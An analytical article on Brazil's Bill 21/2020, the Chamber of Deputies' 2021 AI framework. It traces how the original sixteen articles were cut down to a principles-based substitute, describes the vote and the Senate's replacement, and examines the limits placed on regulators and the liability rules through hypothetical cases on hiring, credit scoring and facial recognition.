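# Brazil's Bill 21/2020: the Chamber of Deputies' first legal framework for artificial intelligence

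## From the first draft to the Chamber's vote, 2020 to 2021

Bill 21/2020 (PL 21/2020, for *projeto de lei*, a bill of ordinary law) was the first general bill on artificial intelligence to pass either house of Brazil's Congress. The Chamber of Deputies approved it on 29 September 2021, as ten articles of principles and guidelines with few binding duties. The Senate never voted on that text. It set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement, and on 10 December 2024 it passed the successor, Bill 2338/2023 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024), and shelved the Chamber's bill.

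A bill that passes one house of Brazil's Congress, the Chamber of Deputies or the Federal Senate, goes to the other for review. If the second house changes it, the bill returns to the first, which decides whether to keep the changes. Within each house, a rapporteur, the legislator who reports on a bill, may propose a complete rewrite called a substitute. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, of the PDT party, filed Bill 21/2020 on 4 February 2020 with sixteen articles. The Chamber passed a ten-article substitute by the rapporteur, Deputy Luisa Canziani, then of the PTB party.

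Brazil had no general AI law when Bismarck filed his bill, but its General Data Protection Law (Law 13.709 of 2018, known as the LGPD) already governed how companies and public bodies handle personal data. Article 20 of the LGPD lets people ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. Bismarck cited the LGPD in his written justification for the bill, along with the AI principles that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted in 2019. The principles are a non-binding recommendation signed by 42 countries, including Brazil. In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, a technical note from a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) judged that the principles had clearly influenced the bill's ethical provisions.

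In April 2021, fourteen months after Bismarck filed the bill, the science ministry issued a national strategy, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA). Its topics include regulation, governance, education, the workforce and the use of AI in government. Silva, Pita and Costa (2022), in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, judged it a weak plan, with little real strategy and no effective means of carrying it out.

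### The original text

Bismarck's sixteen articles defined who is responsible for an AI system and assigned them duties. The central term was "AI agents", which could be individuals, companies, public bodies or entities without legal personality. Krost, a labour judge, explains in the article-by-article commentary *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da Inteligência Artificial* that the bill divided these agents into two groups. Development agents plan and design the system, collect and process its data, build and validate the model, or deploy it. Operation agents run and monitor the system. The bill also defined "interested parties" as anyone the system involves or affects, directly or indirectly.

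Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a software firm's scoring model. The firm would be a development agent and the bank an operation agent. Under Article 7, the applicant could ask at any time which institution was responsible for the system. They could also ask for clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind an adverse result, though the firm and the bank could withhold trade secrets. A third right covered the system's use of sensitive data, a category the LGPD defines. Article 8 confirmed that people could defend these rights in court, individually or collectively.

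Article 9 required agents to disclose who was responsible for the system, supply the information due under Article 7, and ensure that the data complied with the LGPD. They also had to answer for the system's decisions, as provided by law, and protect it continuously against cyberattack. Under the most demanding duty, agents could deploy a system only after properly assessing its objectives, benefits and risks at each phase, and an agent responsible for establishing a system had to shut it down once human control was no longer possible.

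The bill also provided for an AI impact report, in which agents would describe the system's life cycle and the safeguards against risk at each phase. Article 13 let federal, state and municipal governments ask agents to publish such reports, if they justified the need. Salomão and colleagues thought the article too vague about when a government could ask and what the report had to contain, and they feared that the uncertainty would discourage innovation and leave the question to the courts. They had a similar worry about the right to an explanation. Some models are too opaque to explain fully, and some explanation techniques rely on equations that a layperson cannot follow. It was unclear to them whether Article 7 obliged developers to abandon those techniques or whether an explanation for specialists was enough.

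Krost warned that the abstract wording of Bismarck's bill could reduce it to a statement of aspirations. Salomão and colleagues considered it binding, because its justification expressly called the principles, rights and duties mandatory and Article 9 was written as a list of obligations. But they also pointed out that it set no penalties. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, had fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under Bismarck's bill, a person whose rights an agent ignored would mostly have had to sue. The bill was binding but weakly enforced, though still considerably stronger than the version the Chamber passed.

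### What the substitute took out

The table compares the first draft's mechanisms with the approved text, which is available in English as the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020).

| Provision | Original text | Approved text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents | Defined, as developers and operators | Definition dropped, though the word "agents" remains |
| Impact report | Governments could ask agents to publish it | Dropped; in high-risk cases government may request information on security measures |
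| Knowing who is responsible | A right on request | Kept, inside the transparency principle |
| Criteria and procedures | A right to information on those with adverse effects | Narrowed to "general criteria", where there may be a relevant risk to fundamental rights |
| Use of sensitive data | A separate right to information | Dropped |
| Assessment before deployment | A duty | Dropped |
| Shutdown when human control is lost | A duty | Dropped |

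The LGPD protected sensitive data and gave people a right to a review of automated decisions regardless of the bill, so losing those provisions mattered less. Losing the provisions in the last two rows was more serious because nothing in the approved text serves the same purpose. The closest is the principle of "responsible innovation", under which agents document their internal management and take responsibility for results within the limits of their own participation. A developer could satisfy that principle without deciding whether a system was safe to release.

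Canziani's text also dropped three of the social commitments in Bismarck's original bill: respect for labour rights as a foundation of the law, the reduction of social and regional inequalities as an aim, and an instruction that governments prefer open technologies and formats. The approved text still keeps inclusive development as an aim and promises training for a changing job market.

Canziani's substitute also gave people a right to know when they are talking to a chatbot, which the original did not state explicitly. It added an exception letting developers train systems on copyrighted works, provided this did not interfere with the owner's normal exploitation of the work. It also set limits on new AI regulation, made fault-based liability the default, and softened the wording on discrimination.

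### Urgency

The bill went to the Chamber's Committee on Science and Technology, Communication and Informatics on 12 February 2020 and was still there in October. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) records that Bruno Bioni, founder of that data-protection organisation, spoke at a public hearing in the committee. The organisation followed up with a table of suggested redrafts.

On 6 July 2021 the full Chamber took up a request for urgency, a procedure that lets it vote on a bill without waiting for the committees to finish. The official summary, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), shows that the deputies dealt only with urgency, although Digital Policy Alert's *Bill 21/2020 approved by House of Representatives* lists that date as an approval of the bill. Talíria Petrone, speaking for the left-wing party PSOL, used part of her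 time to ask the chair to publish the agenda far enough in advance.

Advisers to the Digital Front, a cross-party group of legislators interested in the digital economy, told Silva and colleagues that the Chamber sped the bill up after seventeen months to get ahead of a rival bill in the Senate. This is the best explanation available, though it comes from the bill's own side. The rival, Bill 872/2021, filed by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo in March 2021, would have put more limits on AI. The Senate had scheduled it for a vote of the full house without sending it through committees, and business groups reacted badly. If the Senate had passed its bill first, it would have been the originating house and had the last word, a position the Chamber kept for itself by moving first.

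The account relies on unnamed advisers, and Silva and colleagues are critics of the bill, though one of them, Marina Pita, discloses that she worked to get the copyright exception into it. But the advisers had no obvious reason to invent a motive that makes their own side look hasty, and the explanation fits the timing. Silva and colleagues' claim that Canziani became rapporteur because she presided over the Digital Front is less convincing, since by their own dates she became its president in October 2021, after the vote.

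### The session of 29 September

The Chamber met by video link. Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), the official summary, records that deputies first dealt with a motion to take the bill off the day's agenda. Canziani then presented her report, and Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party (PT) argued for postponing the discussion by one session, saying the text needed adjustments. Despite both motions, the debate opened the same day.

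After the debate, De Brito announced that the PT was withdrawing its remaining obstruction motions, and the party went on to support the main text. The deputies then voted on Canziani's final version, formally a "global substitute subamendment", a rewrite that a rapporteur offers after other deputies have proposed amendments.

The Chamber passed the bill by 413 votes to 15, according to *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021), a bulletin from the law firm TozziniFreire. PSOL was the only party to vote against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. PSOL had elected only ten deputies in 2018, so some of the 15 votes probably came from members of other parties.

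After the main text of a bill has passed the Chamber, a party can ask for a separate vote on a single amendment. Deputies held such votes on Plenary Amendments 2 and 3, and De Brito spoke first on each. Congresso em Foco describes two PT proposals that the Chamber rejected at this stage. One would have required an impact study, with a public report, before high-risk AI projects were developed. The other called for mechanisms for effective user participation, to prevent social discrimination by AI programs. These are very likely Amendments 2 and 3, but it is unclear which was which, because the news report does not give their numbers and the official summary does not describe their contents.

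The first proposal would have brought back the impact report in a stronger form, requiring it for high-risk projects, whereas the original bill had only let governments ask for its publication. The deputies voted this down, so they left the report out of the substitute deliberately. The next day the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, sent the approved text to the Senate.

### The complaint about haste

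PSOL objected to both the procedure and the result. Petrone told the Chamber that there had been too little discussion and too few public hearings. Researchers had made a similar complaint before the vote. In their note of 16 August 2021, Salomão and colleagues called urgency incompatible with the debate the subject needed, and asked for more hearings, public consultations and a working group. They pointed out that the European Commission had collected 1,215 contributions from companies, citizens, universities and others before publishing its proposal. They nonetheless thought Congress was right to take up the subject.

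According to Silva and colleagues, a small group drafted the text in parliamentary offices and business lobbying pushed it forward. They noted that Article 6 of the approved text requires public consultation before the state adopts rules affecting AI systems, a standard they thought the bill's own drafting had failed to meet.

The supporters could answer in part that almost twenty months had passed since Bismarck filed the bill and twelve weeks since the urgency request, and that the committee had heard outside experts. The drafters also seem to have listened to at least one of the FGV note's researchers, the federal judge Caroline Tauk, since Bismarck named her when thanking people for the bill's approval.

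Canziani argued that the bill took the best of foreign experience, drawing risk-based management from the European Union and the concept of AI from the OECD. The bill's definition of AI partly supports her claim. It keeps the OECD's idea of a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, and adds three groups of techniques that closely match an annex to the Commission's proposal. The Digital Front said the bill's light regulation was deliberate, because the law should guide the use of AI without restricting it, so as not to stifle future innovation. Canziani also warned that failing to approve the bill that day would discourage investment, and Valtenir Pereira of the MDB, a large centrist party, said that Brazil must not fall behind.

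The twenty months before the vote are a weaker defence than they seem, because for most of that time the public was discussing a different version of the bill. As late as mid-August, the FGV researchers were commenting on Bismarck's sixteen articles, with their duties and impact report. Six weeks later the Chamber passed a text without most of them. The argument for flexibility is about what kind of law to pass, and it would have been just as good after another round of hearings. The investment argument does bear on timing, but a delay of a few weeks would hardly have decided whether companies invested in Brazil, especially as the bill still had to go through the Senate. The race with Bill 872/2021 explains the date of the vote much better.

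## How the bill would have limited AI regulation

Most of the approved text instructs the government. It includes some principles for developers and operators, but its firmest wording covers when ministries and agencies could regulate AI, what they had to weigh beforehand and whom they had to consult.

Articles 3 and 4 set out the values behind those instructions. Article 3 makes scientific and technological development the purpose of AI in Brazil, with further aims such as higher productivity, a competitive place in global value chains, better public services and environmental protection. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, including free enterprise, freedom of business models, human rights, non-discrimination and privacy. It doesn't rank them, so an official could have cited the list to support either a strict rule or a lenient one. Data Privacy Brasil had called the aims in Bismarck's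 original text excessively economic, and the approved aims are more so. TozziniFreire Advogados (2022), the business law firm, defended most of the bill in a letter to the Senate's commission of jurists, but even it wanted Article 3 to mention human rights and dignity.

### Which systems the bill covered

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that pursues goals set by humans. The system can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings by processing data, and it produces predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article's examples of AI techniques are machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods. The definition excludes automation that follows only predefined parameters and cannot learn in this way.

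The bill would not have covered a benefits calculator that a welfare agency's programmers wrote to award a fixed sum per child to any household below a certain income, because such a program gives the same answer to the same facts until someone rewrites it. It would have been excluded even if a mistake in the code led the agency to turn away thousands of families.

It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the "knowledge or logic" group. The standard example is an expert system, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis by combining several hundred if-then rules written by doctors. Article 2 names the technique, but such a system learns nothing from data and so seems to fail the main definition. The bill would most likely have covered knowledge-based systems only if they could also learn, which would have excluded most traditional ones. A court might have read "learn" loosely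 to give Article 2's mention of these systems some effect.

Neither the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 nor Bismarck's definition included a learning requirement. *Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an analysis that the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) sent to the commission of jurists, describes the approved definition as closely aligned with the EU's. The two definitions do list similar techniques, but the learning requirement makes the Brazilian one narrower. In an FGV note on the original text, Salomão and colleagues had recommended a definition centred on machine learning, and the approved text moved partway towards one.

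Because the bill mainly restrained the state, the narrower definition would have left the government free to regulate the benefits calculator without meeting any of the bill's conditions, even though it would have had to meet them to regulate a learning system that did the same job.

### The conditions for a new rule

Article 6 opens with "subsidiary intervention". In the Chamber of Deputies' English version, the state may make specific rules for AI uses "only when absolutely necessary to guarantee compliance with the provisions of current legislation". A regulator would have needed both a very strong case and an existing law that the rule would help enforce. On a strict reading, it could not have acted against a new kind of harm that no law yet covered. Congress still could have, because a later law can depart from an earlier one, so the restriction would have limited mainly ministries and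 agencies.

The bill would have left regulation to the competent body in each sector. TozziniFreire Advogados named the central bank and the telecoms, insurance, securities and competition regulators as bodies that already dealt with AI in their fields. ICNL objected that the bill never identified which bodies had authority. This omission matters more for software that ranks job applicants, where no sector regulator is obviously responsible, than for banking, where the supervisor is well known.

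The regulator would then have had to match any rule to the concrete risks of each system and their probability. It would have had to weigh those risks against the system's potential social and economic benefits and against the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. The comparison with non-AI systems is sensible, because if software makes fewer mistakes than whatever it replaces, a rule that keeps it off the market may do harm. But the reference to "each system" is hard to apply to rules for a whole category, and the article gives no factors for judging risk. ICNL suggested several, including the degree of human control, the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and how easily someone could detect and remedy it. ICNL feared that without such factors, officials would decide case by case and inconsistently.

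Before adopting any rule affecting the development or operation of AI, the state would also have had to gather evidence, hold a public consultation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis under a 2020 decree and the Economic Freedom Act of 2019. The consultation requirement had no exception for emergencies.

Two further paragraphs of Article 6 distinguish low risk from high risk. In the Portuguese text from the Câmara dos Deputados, the public administration *deverá* (must) encourage responsible innovation with flexible techniques where the risk is low. Where it finds a high risk, it *poderá* (may) request information on security measures and safeguards, subject to trade secrets. This is awkward because a regulator would have had to establish that a system was high-risk before requesting the information that would help it judge the risk. Article 8 would have eased the problem slightly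 by having sector bodies monitor how companies managed risk in specific cases, but it gave them no new power to inspect.

### Self-regulation and federal control

Article 4 encouraged companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct and guides to good practice, which "may serve as indicative elements of compliance". A company accused of ignoring the law could have cited its own code as evidence of compliance, though not as conclusive proof. Nobody had to approve the code first, and it only had to respect the bill's general principles and "good global practices". Article 8 also required sector bodies to recognise self-regulatory institutions, but set no criteria for their independence or their handling of complaints. ICNL accepted that self-regulation might suit lower-risk systems and companies that valued their reputation. It expected commercial pressure to lead other companies to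 abandon their standards, with no outside body to hold them to account.

Under Article 7, every level of government is to promote AI by encouraging research and adoption and by using tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision for a limited time. But Article 9 reserves regulation to the federal government by classing AI systems as products of informatics, a field in which the Constitution lets the federal government legislate. A city probably could not have passed its own law restricting how companies used facial recognition, although it could have promoted the technology. The courts might have had to settle where this limit lay, because the Constitution also lets states legislate on health and consumer protection.

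### How a health regulator could have required testing

Suppose a federal health regulator wants companies to test chest X-ray software on patients in Brazilian hospitals before selling it. The software is a machine-learning model, so the definition of AI in Article 2 probably covers it. The regulator might try to avoid Article 6 by arguing that the definition excludes models that stop learning once their developers have finished training them. That argument would probably fail, because the bill lists supervised learning as an example of AI, and developers often train supervised models before release and then leave them unchanged.

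The regulator clearly has authority over health products, so it satisfies the rule on sector bodies. But Article 8 requires those bodies to follow federal executive regulations when they apply the guidelines, so the regulator might have to wait for a presidential decree.

The regulator must then show that testing is absolutely necessary to enforce an existing law. If health law already requires medical products to be safe, the regulator can argue that a model trained on foreign patients may not be safe for Brazilian ones. The manufacturer can reply that foreign test results or a voluntary code would be enough. The regulator could also rely on the bill itself, which would be part of "current legislation" once in force. Article 5 includes a principle of security and prevention, which calls for measures to manage risk throughout a system's life. Testing could be necessary to comply with that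 principle, but the principle also takes economic feasibility into account, so the manufacturer could object to the cost of testing.

The comparison of risks could be the hardest step. If the software missed 8 of every 100 pneumonia cases and the hospitals' current method missed 12, the manufacturer would argue that the software was safer and that delay would lead to deaths in towns without a radiologist. The regulator might answer that the software misses 20 in 100 on older X-ray machines, but the regulator would need data to know that. It could request information on the company's safeguards only after finding a high risk, and the company could withhold trade secrets. It is also unclear whether a doctor reading an X-ray unaided counts as a "similar system" for the comparison.

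If the regulator got this far, it would still have to publish its proposal for consultation and complete the impact analysis. A manufacturer could then challenge the rule in court over any step the regulator had handled badly.

A health regulator could still have required companies to test diagnostic AI. Article 8, II requires sector bodies to "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities", which is broad enough to cover a duty to test, a hospital's right to see the results and a decision about who is responsible for errors. The best way to reconcile it with Article 6 is to treat Article 8 as the source of the power and Article 6 as the limit on its use. The regulator might also have avoided the "absolutely necessary" standard, which applies only to rules specific to AI, by requiring trials of all diagnostic software, with or without AI. It would still have needed a consultation and an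 impact analysis, because those apply to any rule that affects AI systems. To punish a company that refused to test, it would have had to rely on penalties in existing health law.

### The missing sanctions and high-risk list

The bill's critics focused on how little it required of companies. The Brazilian Report described it as principles-based regulation without specific provisions on rights and obligations. That is slightly overstated, since the bill included transparency rights and liability rules. For high-risk systems, ICNL similarly found no specific requirements beyond the possible information request, no further means of enforcement and no power to ban a use of AI outright.

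Data Privacy Brasil and the FGV researchers made related criticisms of the original text, which apply only partly to the approved version. Data Privacy Brasil thought Bismarck's sixteen articles relied too heavily on principles and had too little coercive force. This is even more true of the approved text, which dropped most of the original duties. The approved text also still had no penalties, an omission Salomão and colleagues had criticised. But their finding that the bill was binding rested largely on the original list of duties, so it does not automatically apply to the version that passed.

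Critics often compared the bill with the European proposal, which sorted AI by level of risk. The European proposal prohibited some uses, such as systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques, and set stricter requirements for high-risk uses, including law enforcement, critical infrastructure, border control and the administration of justice. Below its highest tier of fines, it set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for most other breaches, and up to €10 million or 2% for companies that gave the authorities false or misleading information in reply to a request. The approved text of the Brazilian bill has no penalty for companies that give a regulator false information or fail to respond.

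Canziani deliberately left out the bans and the high-risk list. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, by Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, quotes her report on the bill, in which she contrasted her approach with Europe's and left those definitions to later legislation, regulation or self-regulation by each sector. She worried that ignorance about a new technology could lead to excessive regulation that discouraged its use. Figueira and colleagues, one of whom directs Data Privacy Brasil's research association, concluded that opponents of state regulation had captured the debate.

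Her caution about fixing a detailed list in law is reasonable, but the bill could have given regulators a starting point. Brazil's AI strategy described high-risk applications as those that could significantly affect individuals, such as life-threatening uses in health care and the monitoring of public spaces for security. Even a short definition like this would have spared the health regulator much of the argument over whether diagnostic software was high-risk.

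The lack of a central authority is a weaker objection. Data Privacy Brasil wanted a council of government, business, civil society and researchers to stop regulators from working in isolation, but noted that such councils in Brazil usually have no binding powers. It also cited an article on the news site Jota in which Ivo Correa argued against a single powerful AI regulator because health, policing and aviation need very different rules. The approved text only encourages collaborative governance mechanisms, so no one would have been responsible for coordinating the sector bodies.

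The bill would have required little of companies, but it would have bound regulators, and a company could have invoked Article 6 against them in court. The criticism that the bill bound nobody is therefore only partly right.

### The case for flexibility

Canziani defended the bill partly by arguing that the technology is dynamic and constantly evolving, The Rio Times reported. The law firm TozziniFreire Advogados likewise argued that detailed duties could become obsolete or obstruct particular industries, whereas general principles would last. It said Brazil needed no new supervisory body because existing regulators already knew their sectors and some had run regulatory sandboxes. The firm also opposed compulsory audits, which it thought could expose trade secrets and discourage companies from developing AI.

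These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a statute and let regulators fill it in, but they do not justify the "absolutely necessary" test. If AI changes quickly, regulators need to be able to change their rules quickly too, and Article 6 would have slowed them down. The argument for relying on existing sector law is also stronger for banks and insurers than for uses of AI that no regulator clearly supervises.

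TozziniFreire Advogados also warned that a law requiring algorithms to be free of all bias and error would discourage development, because nobody can build such an algorithm. This is true, but lawmakers could require much less than perfection, as one set of proposed amendments did.

### The Maranhão amendments

Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues drafted new chapters for Canziani's substitute in *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20*. The chapters would have kept much of the substitute's flexibility while giving companies real duties. Juliano Maranhão later joined the commission of jurists, whose members are named in the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*.

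Under the amendments, a company could not put a high-risk system into use until it had set up and documented a system for managing the risks. It would have to:

- analyse the likely effects of the system, including foreseeable misuse;
- check its training and test data, and control for discriminatory bias;
- document how the system worked and keep automatic records of its operation;
- provide an interface that auditors could examine effectively;
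- tell people when they were dealing with AI, and make the system's decisions transparent;
- test for levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to the system's purpose.

The drafters left it to a law or a regulator to designate high-risk uses, based on risks to civil liberties and fundamental rights, instead of fixing a list. This addresses Canziani's worry about writing today's technology into a statute. It would also have made the health regulator's task much easier, because once the regulator had designated diagnostic software as high-risk, the law itself would have required testing. The regulator would probably still have needed a consultation and an impact analysis to make the designation.

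Maranhão and colleagues kept self-regulation but added outside checks. Authorities could recognise codes of conduct, accredited bodies could monitor compliance with them, and third parties could certify systems. For systems below the high-risk level, joining a validated code would count as proof that a company had taken the measures the code covered. A self-regulatory institution would need a complaints platform, independent analysts drawn from different parts of society and an independent ombudsman to gain recognition from the science ministry, and would have to report every six months.

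The approved text also gives people a right to know when they are dealing with AI. But it does not require companies to set up a risk-management system before putting a high-risk product into use, and it has no accredited monitors or certification. The amendments, however, set no fines and referred to a "competent control authority" without naming one.

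## What the bill offered people harmed by AI

Brazilian civil law has two ways of deciding who pays for harm. Under fault-based liability, which Brazilian lawyers call subjective, an injured person must prove the harm, its cause, and the defendant's intent or negligence. Under strict liability, which they call objective, the injured person does not have to prove intent or negligence. This difference can decide a case involving AI, because the company usually holds the evidence of negligence, such as test results and training data records.

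Bismarck's original text made agents answer for a system's decisions as the law provided, which left the choice between the two to existing statutes. Canziani's text made the choice itself, in item VI of Article 6, and by late October 2021 a group of specialists had sent the Senate an open letter criticising it. According to Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, legal scholars who compared the bill with European work on AI liability, the letter called the likely result *irresponsabilização generalizada*, roughly a general escape from liability.

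### The fault-based default

In the Chamber of Deputies' English version, the rules on the liability of AI developers and operators "shall be based on subjective liability", "unless otherwise provided for in Law". The rules also had to consider each one's effective participation, the specific damage to avoid or remedy, and how developers and operators could show compliance through reasonable efforts in line with international standards and best market practices.

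Item VI is one of the guidelines for the state when it regulates AI, so on its face it guides future rule-makers in writing liability rules and does not directly require judges to demand proof of fault. Anderson Schreiber, a civil-law professor who had attacked the provision in the press in 2021, criticized this approach at a hearing of the Senate's commission of jurists (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He argued that one ordinary law cannot usefully state a preference for a later ordinary law to follow, since the later law would have to settle the matter anyway.

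The default might also have changed less than its critics feared. Caitlin Mulholland, another civil-law professor at the hearing, wanted strict liability to be the general rule for AI, but she acknowledged that traditional doctrine starts from fault. Article 927 of the Civil Code makes an exception for activities that by their nature create risks for others. Schreiber thought this exception would cover AI, and the phrase "unless otherwise provided for in Law" seems to keep it in force.

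But the Civil Code does not list the risky activities. A judge has to decide whether screening CVs with software, for example, is one of them. A new AI law that preferred fault would have been a good reason to decide it was not, so Item VI would probably have harmed claimants mostly in doubtful cases like this.

The instruction to consider "effective participation" would have been hard to apply. Filipe Medon, a jurist who wrote against the substitute in 2021 and later helped moderate the Senate hearing, pointed out that designers, programmers, operators and users can all affect what a system does. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto doubted that anyone could measure their separate contributions, and preferred the European idea of directing claims at the operator. The approved text had dropped the original definitions of development and operation agents, which would at least have given courts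 a starting point.

The bill only required rule-makers to take best practice into account, so following it would not have been a complete defence. Courts judging negligence already ask what a careful professional would have done. But "best market practices" are largely what companies choose to do, and Article 4 would have let them cite their own codes of conduct as evidence of compliance. If few companies tested for a certain kind of error, a developer could have argued that failing to test for it was normal.

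### What the critics wanted instead

Not all the critics wanted strict liability for every use of AI. Schreiber compared a single liability regime for AI to a single regime for every use of medical technique. He noted that the Consumer Code already treats a company and a self-employed professional differently even when they use the same technique. He thought existing law could handle most new uses of AI, and that any special rules should start from particular uses.

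Deputy Bohn Gass had proposed something similar in an amendment that the Chamber rejected. It would have based the choice of regime on the type of AI, the risk it created, its degree of autonomy from humans and the nature of the agents involved. To illustrate autonomy, Medon noted that a self-driving car that needs a human driver ready to take over raises different questions from one that does not. According to Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, critics later recommended the amendment's wording to the Senate.

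Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues called the bill's liability provisions "at once inconsistent and harmful" in *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS), a Brazilian research group, submitted to the commission of jurists. They proposed strict liability for companies and institutions, and fault-based liability for individuals such as employees, researchers and programmers. A court could still make an individual disprove fault if he or she was better placed to produce the evidence. They argued that releasing companies from the cost of errors would shift that cost to people who were already vulnerable.

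The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), or Rights in Network Coalition, which has 51 academic and civil-society member organisations, also told the commission that fault-based liability could not deal properly with harm from AI. It complained that consumers would have to prove the damage they had suffered. This second objection is weak, since claimants have to prove damage under strict liability too, and the bill had a separate rule for consumers.

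The network also worried that, in competition cases, companies might claim nobody was at fault if pricing algorithms kept prices high without a human order. Brazil's 2011 competition law already addresses much of this concern because it defines infringements by companies regardless of fault, and Article 4 of the bill expressly kept that law in place.

Supporters defended the bill on grounds of innovation and legal certainty. AIRES PUCRS's *Contribuições escritas* (2022), a note from an AI-ethics society and two graduate programmes at a university in Porto Alegre, lists greater legal certainty among the bill's aims. A reasonable argument for fault-based liability is that a small firm supplying a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it, and strict liability could make the firm pay for their mistakes.

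Item VI gave that firm little certainty, though, because any other law could displace the default and nobody could predict how a court would measure participation. Ana Frazão, a jurist who criticised the bill in 2021, thought that small and new companies needed adequate regulation to compete with the technology giants. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede answered the innovation argument by pointing to the Consumer Code of 1990. Businesses, especially advertisers and large conglomerates, resisted the code at first but later set up customer-service departments and ombudsmen in response.

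### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a private employer uses a vendor's software to screen job applications. Among people with similar records, the software passes 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women. A woman it rejects sues the employer and the vendor.

A woman whose job application is rejected by an employer's software is not buying anything from the employer or the software vendor, so the bill's consumer exception probably does not help her. Krost, the labour judge, noted in his commentary on the original text that employers can be strictly liable for the risks of their business, but she is not yet an employee. If a court applied the fault-based default, she would have to prove that she suffered harm, that the software caused it, and that the employer or the vendor was negligent. The vendor could reply that it had run the bias tests in its industry's code, and the employer that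 it had trusted the vendor. She knows only that she was turned down, while the companies hold the figures for men and women that she would need as evidence.

Her best route would have been the LGPD, Brazil's data-protection law. It forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes and provides for compensation when a breach of data-protection law causes harm. A judge can also shift the burden of proof to the company if the claim is plausible or the claimant would struggle to get evidence. Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether liability under the LGPD is strict, so the bill's preference for fault-based liability could have influenced that debate too.

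### A bank customer refused credit

Suppose a bank refuses a customer a loan because a scoring firm's model has confused her with someone who has unpaid debts. This is a consumer relationship, so paragraph 3 of Article 6 applies and the bank is liable regardless of fault. The customer has to prove that the refusal harmed her and that it came from the bank's service, but not that anyone was careless. Under the Consumer Code, the bank could avoid liability by proving that the service had no defect, or that the customer or a third party was solely to blame.

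Under paragraph 3, a victim could recover from each agent only "within the limit of their effective participation in the harmful event". The Consumer Code, by contrast, generally makes suppliers who contribute to the same harm jointly liable, so the consumer can collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. Silva and colleagues at IRIS defended compensating the victim promptly and sorting out fault within the supply chain afterwards.

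If the customer loses R$10,000 and a court attributes 70% of the harm to the bank and 30% to the scoring firm, joint liability lets her collect all R$10,000 from the bank. On a literal reading of paragraph 3, the bank owes her only R$7,000, and she has to pursue the scoring firm for the other R$3,000. If the firm is bankrupt, she loses that money. She might also have to help establish the percentages, which depend on how the two companies built and used a model she has never seen.

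However, the same paragraph of the Câmara dos Deputados' Portuguese text says *observada a Lei nº 8.078*, meaning that the Consumer Code must be observed, and Article 4 calls for harmony with the Code. A court could therefore have applied the limit only when the bank and the scoring firm divided liability between themselves. That is the better reading because it gives effect to both phrases. But the bank would have had a respectable argument for the other reading, since the bill would have been the later and more specific law. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by deleting the limit or mentioning joint liability.

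### A false police face match

*The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* links predictive algorithms and facial recognition to numerous wrongful arrests in Brazil, and reports that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a February 2022 commentary on the bill from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, gives the same percentage, but only for detentions with recorded data on skin colour. It uses these arrests as its main example of what was wrong with item VI, which it argues would require anyone harmed by an AI system to identify a specific agent and prove that agent's fault.

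People harmed by police use of AI would not have to prove intent or fault. Paragraph 4 makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for damage that their agents cause to others. Intent or fault matters only if the state later tries to recover the money from the responsible official. The paragraph repeats Article 37, paragraph 6, of the Constitution word for word, and Brazilian courts have long read that provision as imposing strict liability. The protection would have applied even without paragraph 4, because an ordinary law cannot override the Constitution.

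A man arrested after a false match would therefore have to prove the arrest, the harm, and the link between them. He would not have to explain why the software failed or show that an officer used it carelessly. He could still lose, as he could without the bill. Brazilian courts do not compensate every innocent person who is arrested, and the state might argue that the officers had acted lawfully on the information they had.

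The commentary is more convincing if he sues the software company. Selling a product to the police does not obviously make a company a provider of public services, so paragraph 4 probably would not cover it. He might argue that consumer law also protects bystanders injured by a defective product, but the buyer is a police force, so the argument is uncertain. Otherwise the default rule of fault-based liability would apply, and the company would rely on trade secrets and best practice in its defense. Victims have a reason to look for a private defendant because Brazilian governments can take years to pay court judgments.

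The Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted to ban predictive policing and facial recognition in public spaces to prevent such arrests altogether, which no liability rule can do.

### The wording on discrimination

Bismarck's text forbade using AI for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes. The approved principle of non-discrimination provides only for "mitigation of the possibility" of such use. Another principle, "search for neutrality", recommends that agents identify and mitigate biases contrary to existing law.

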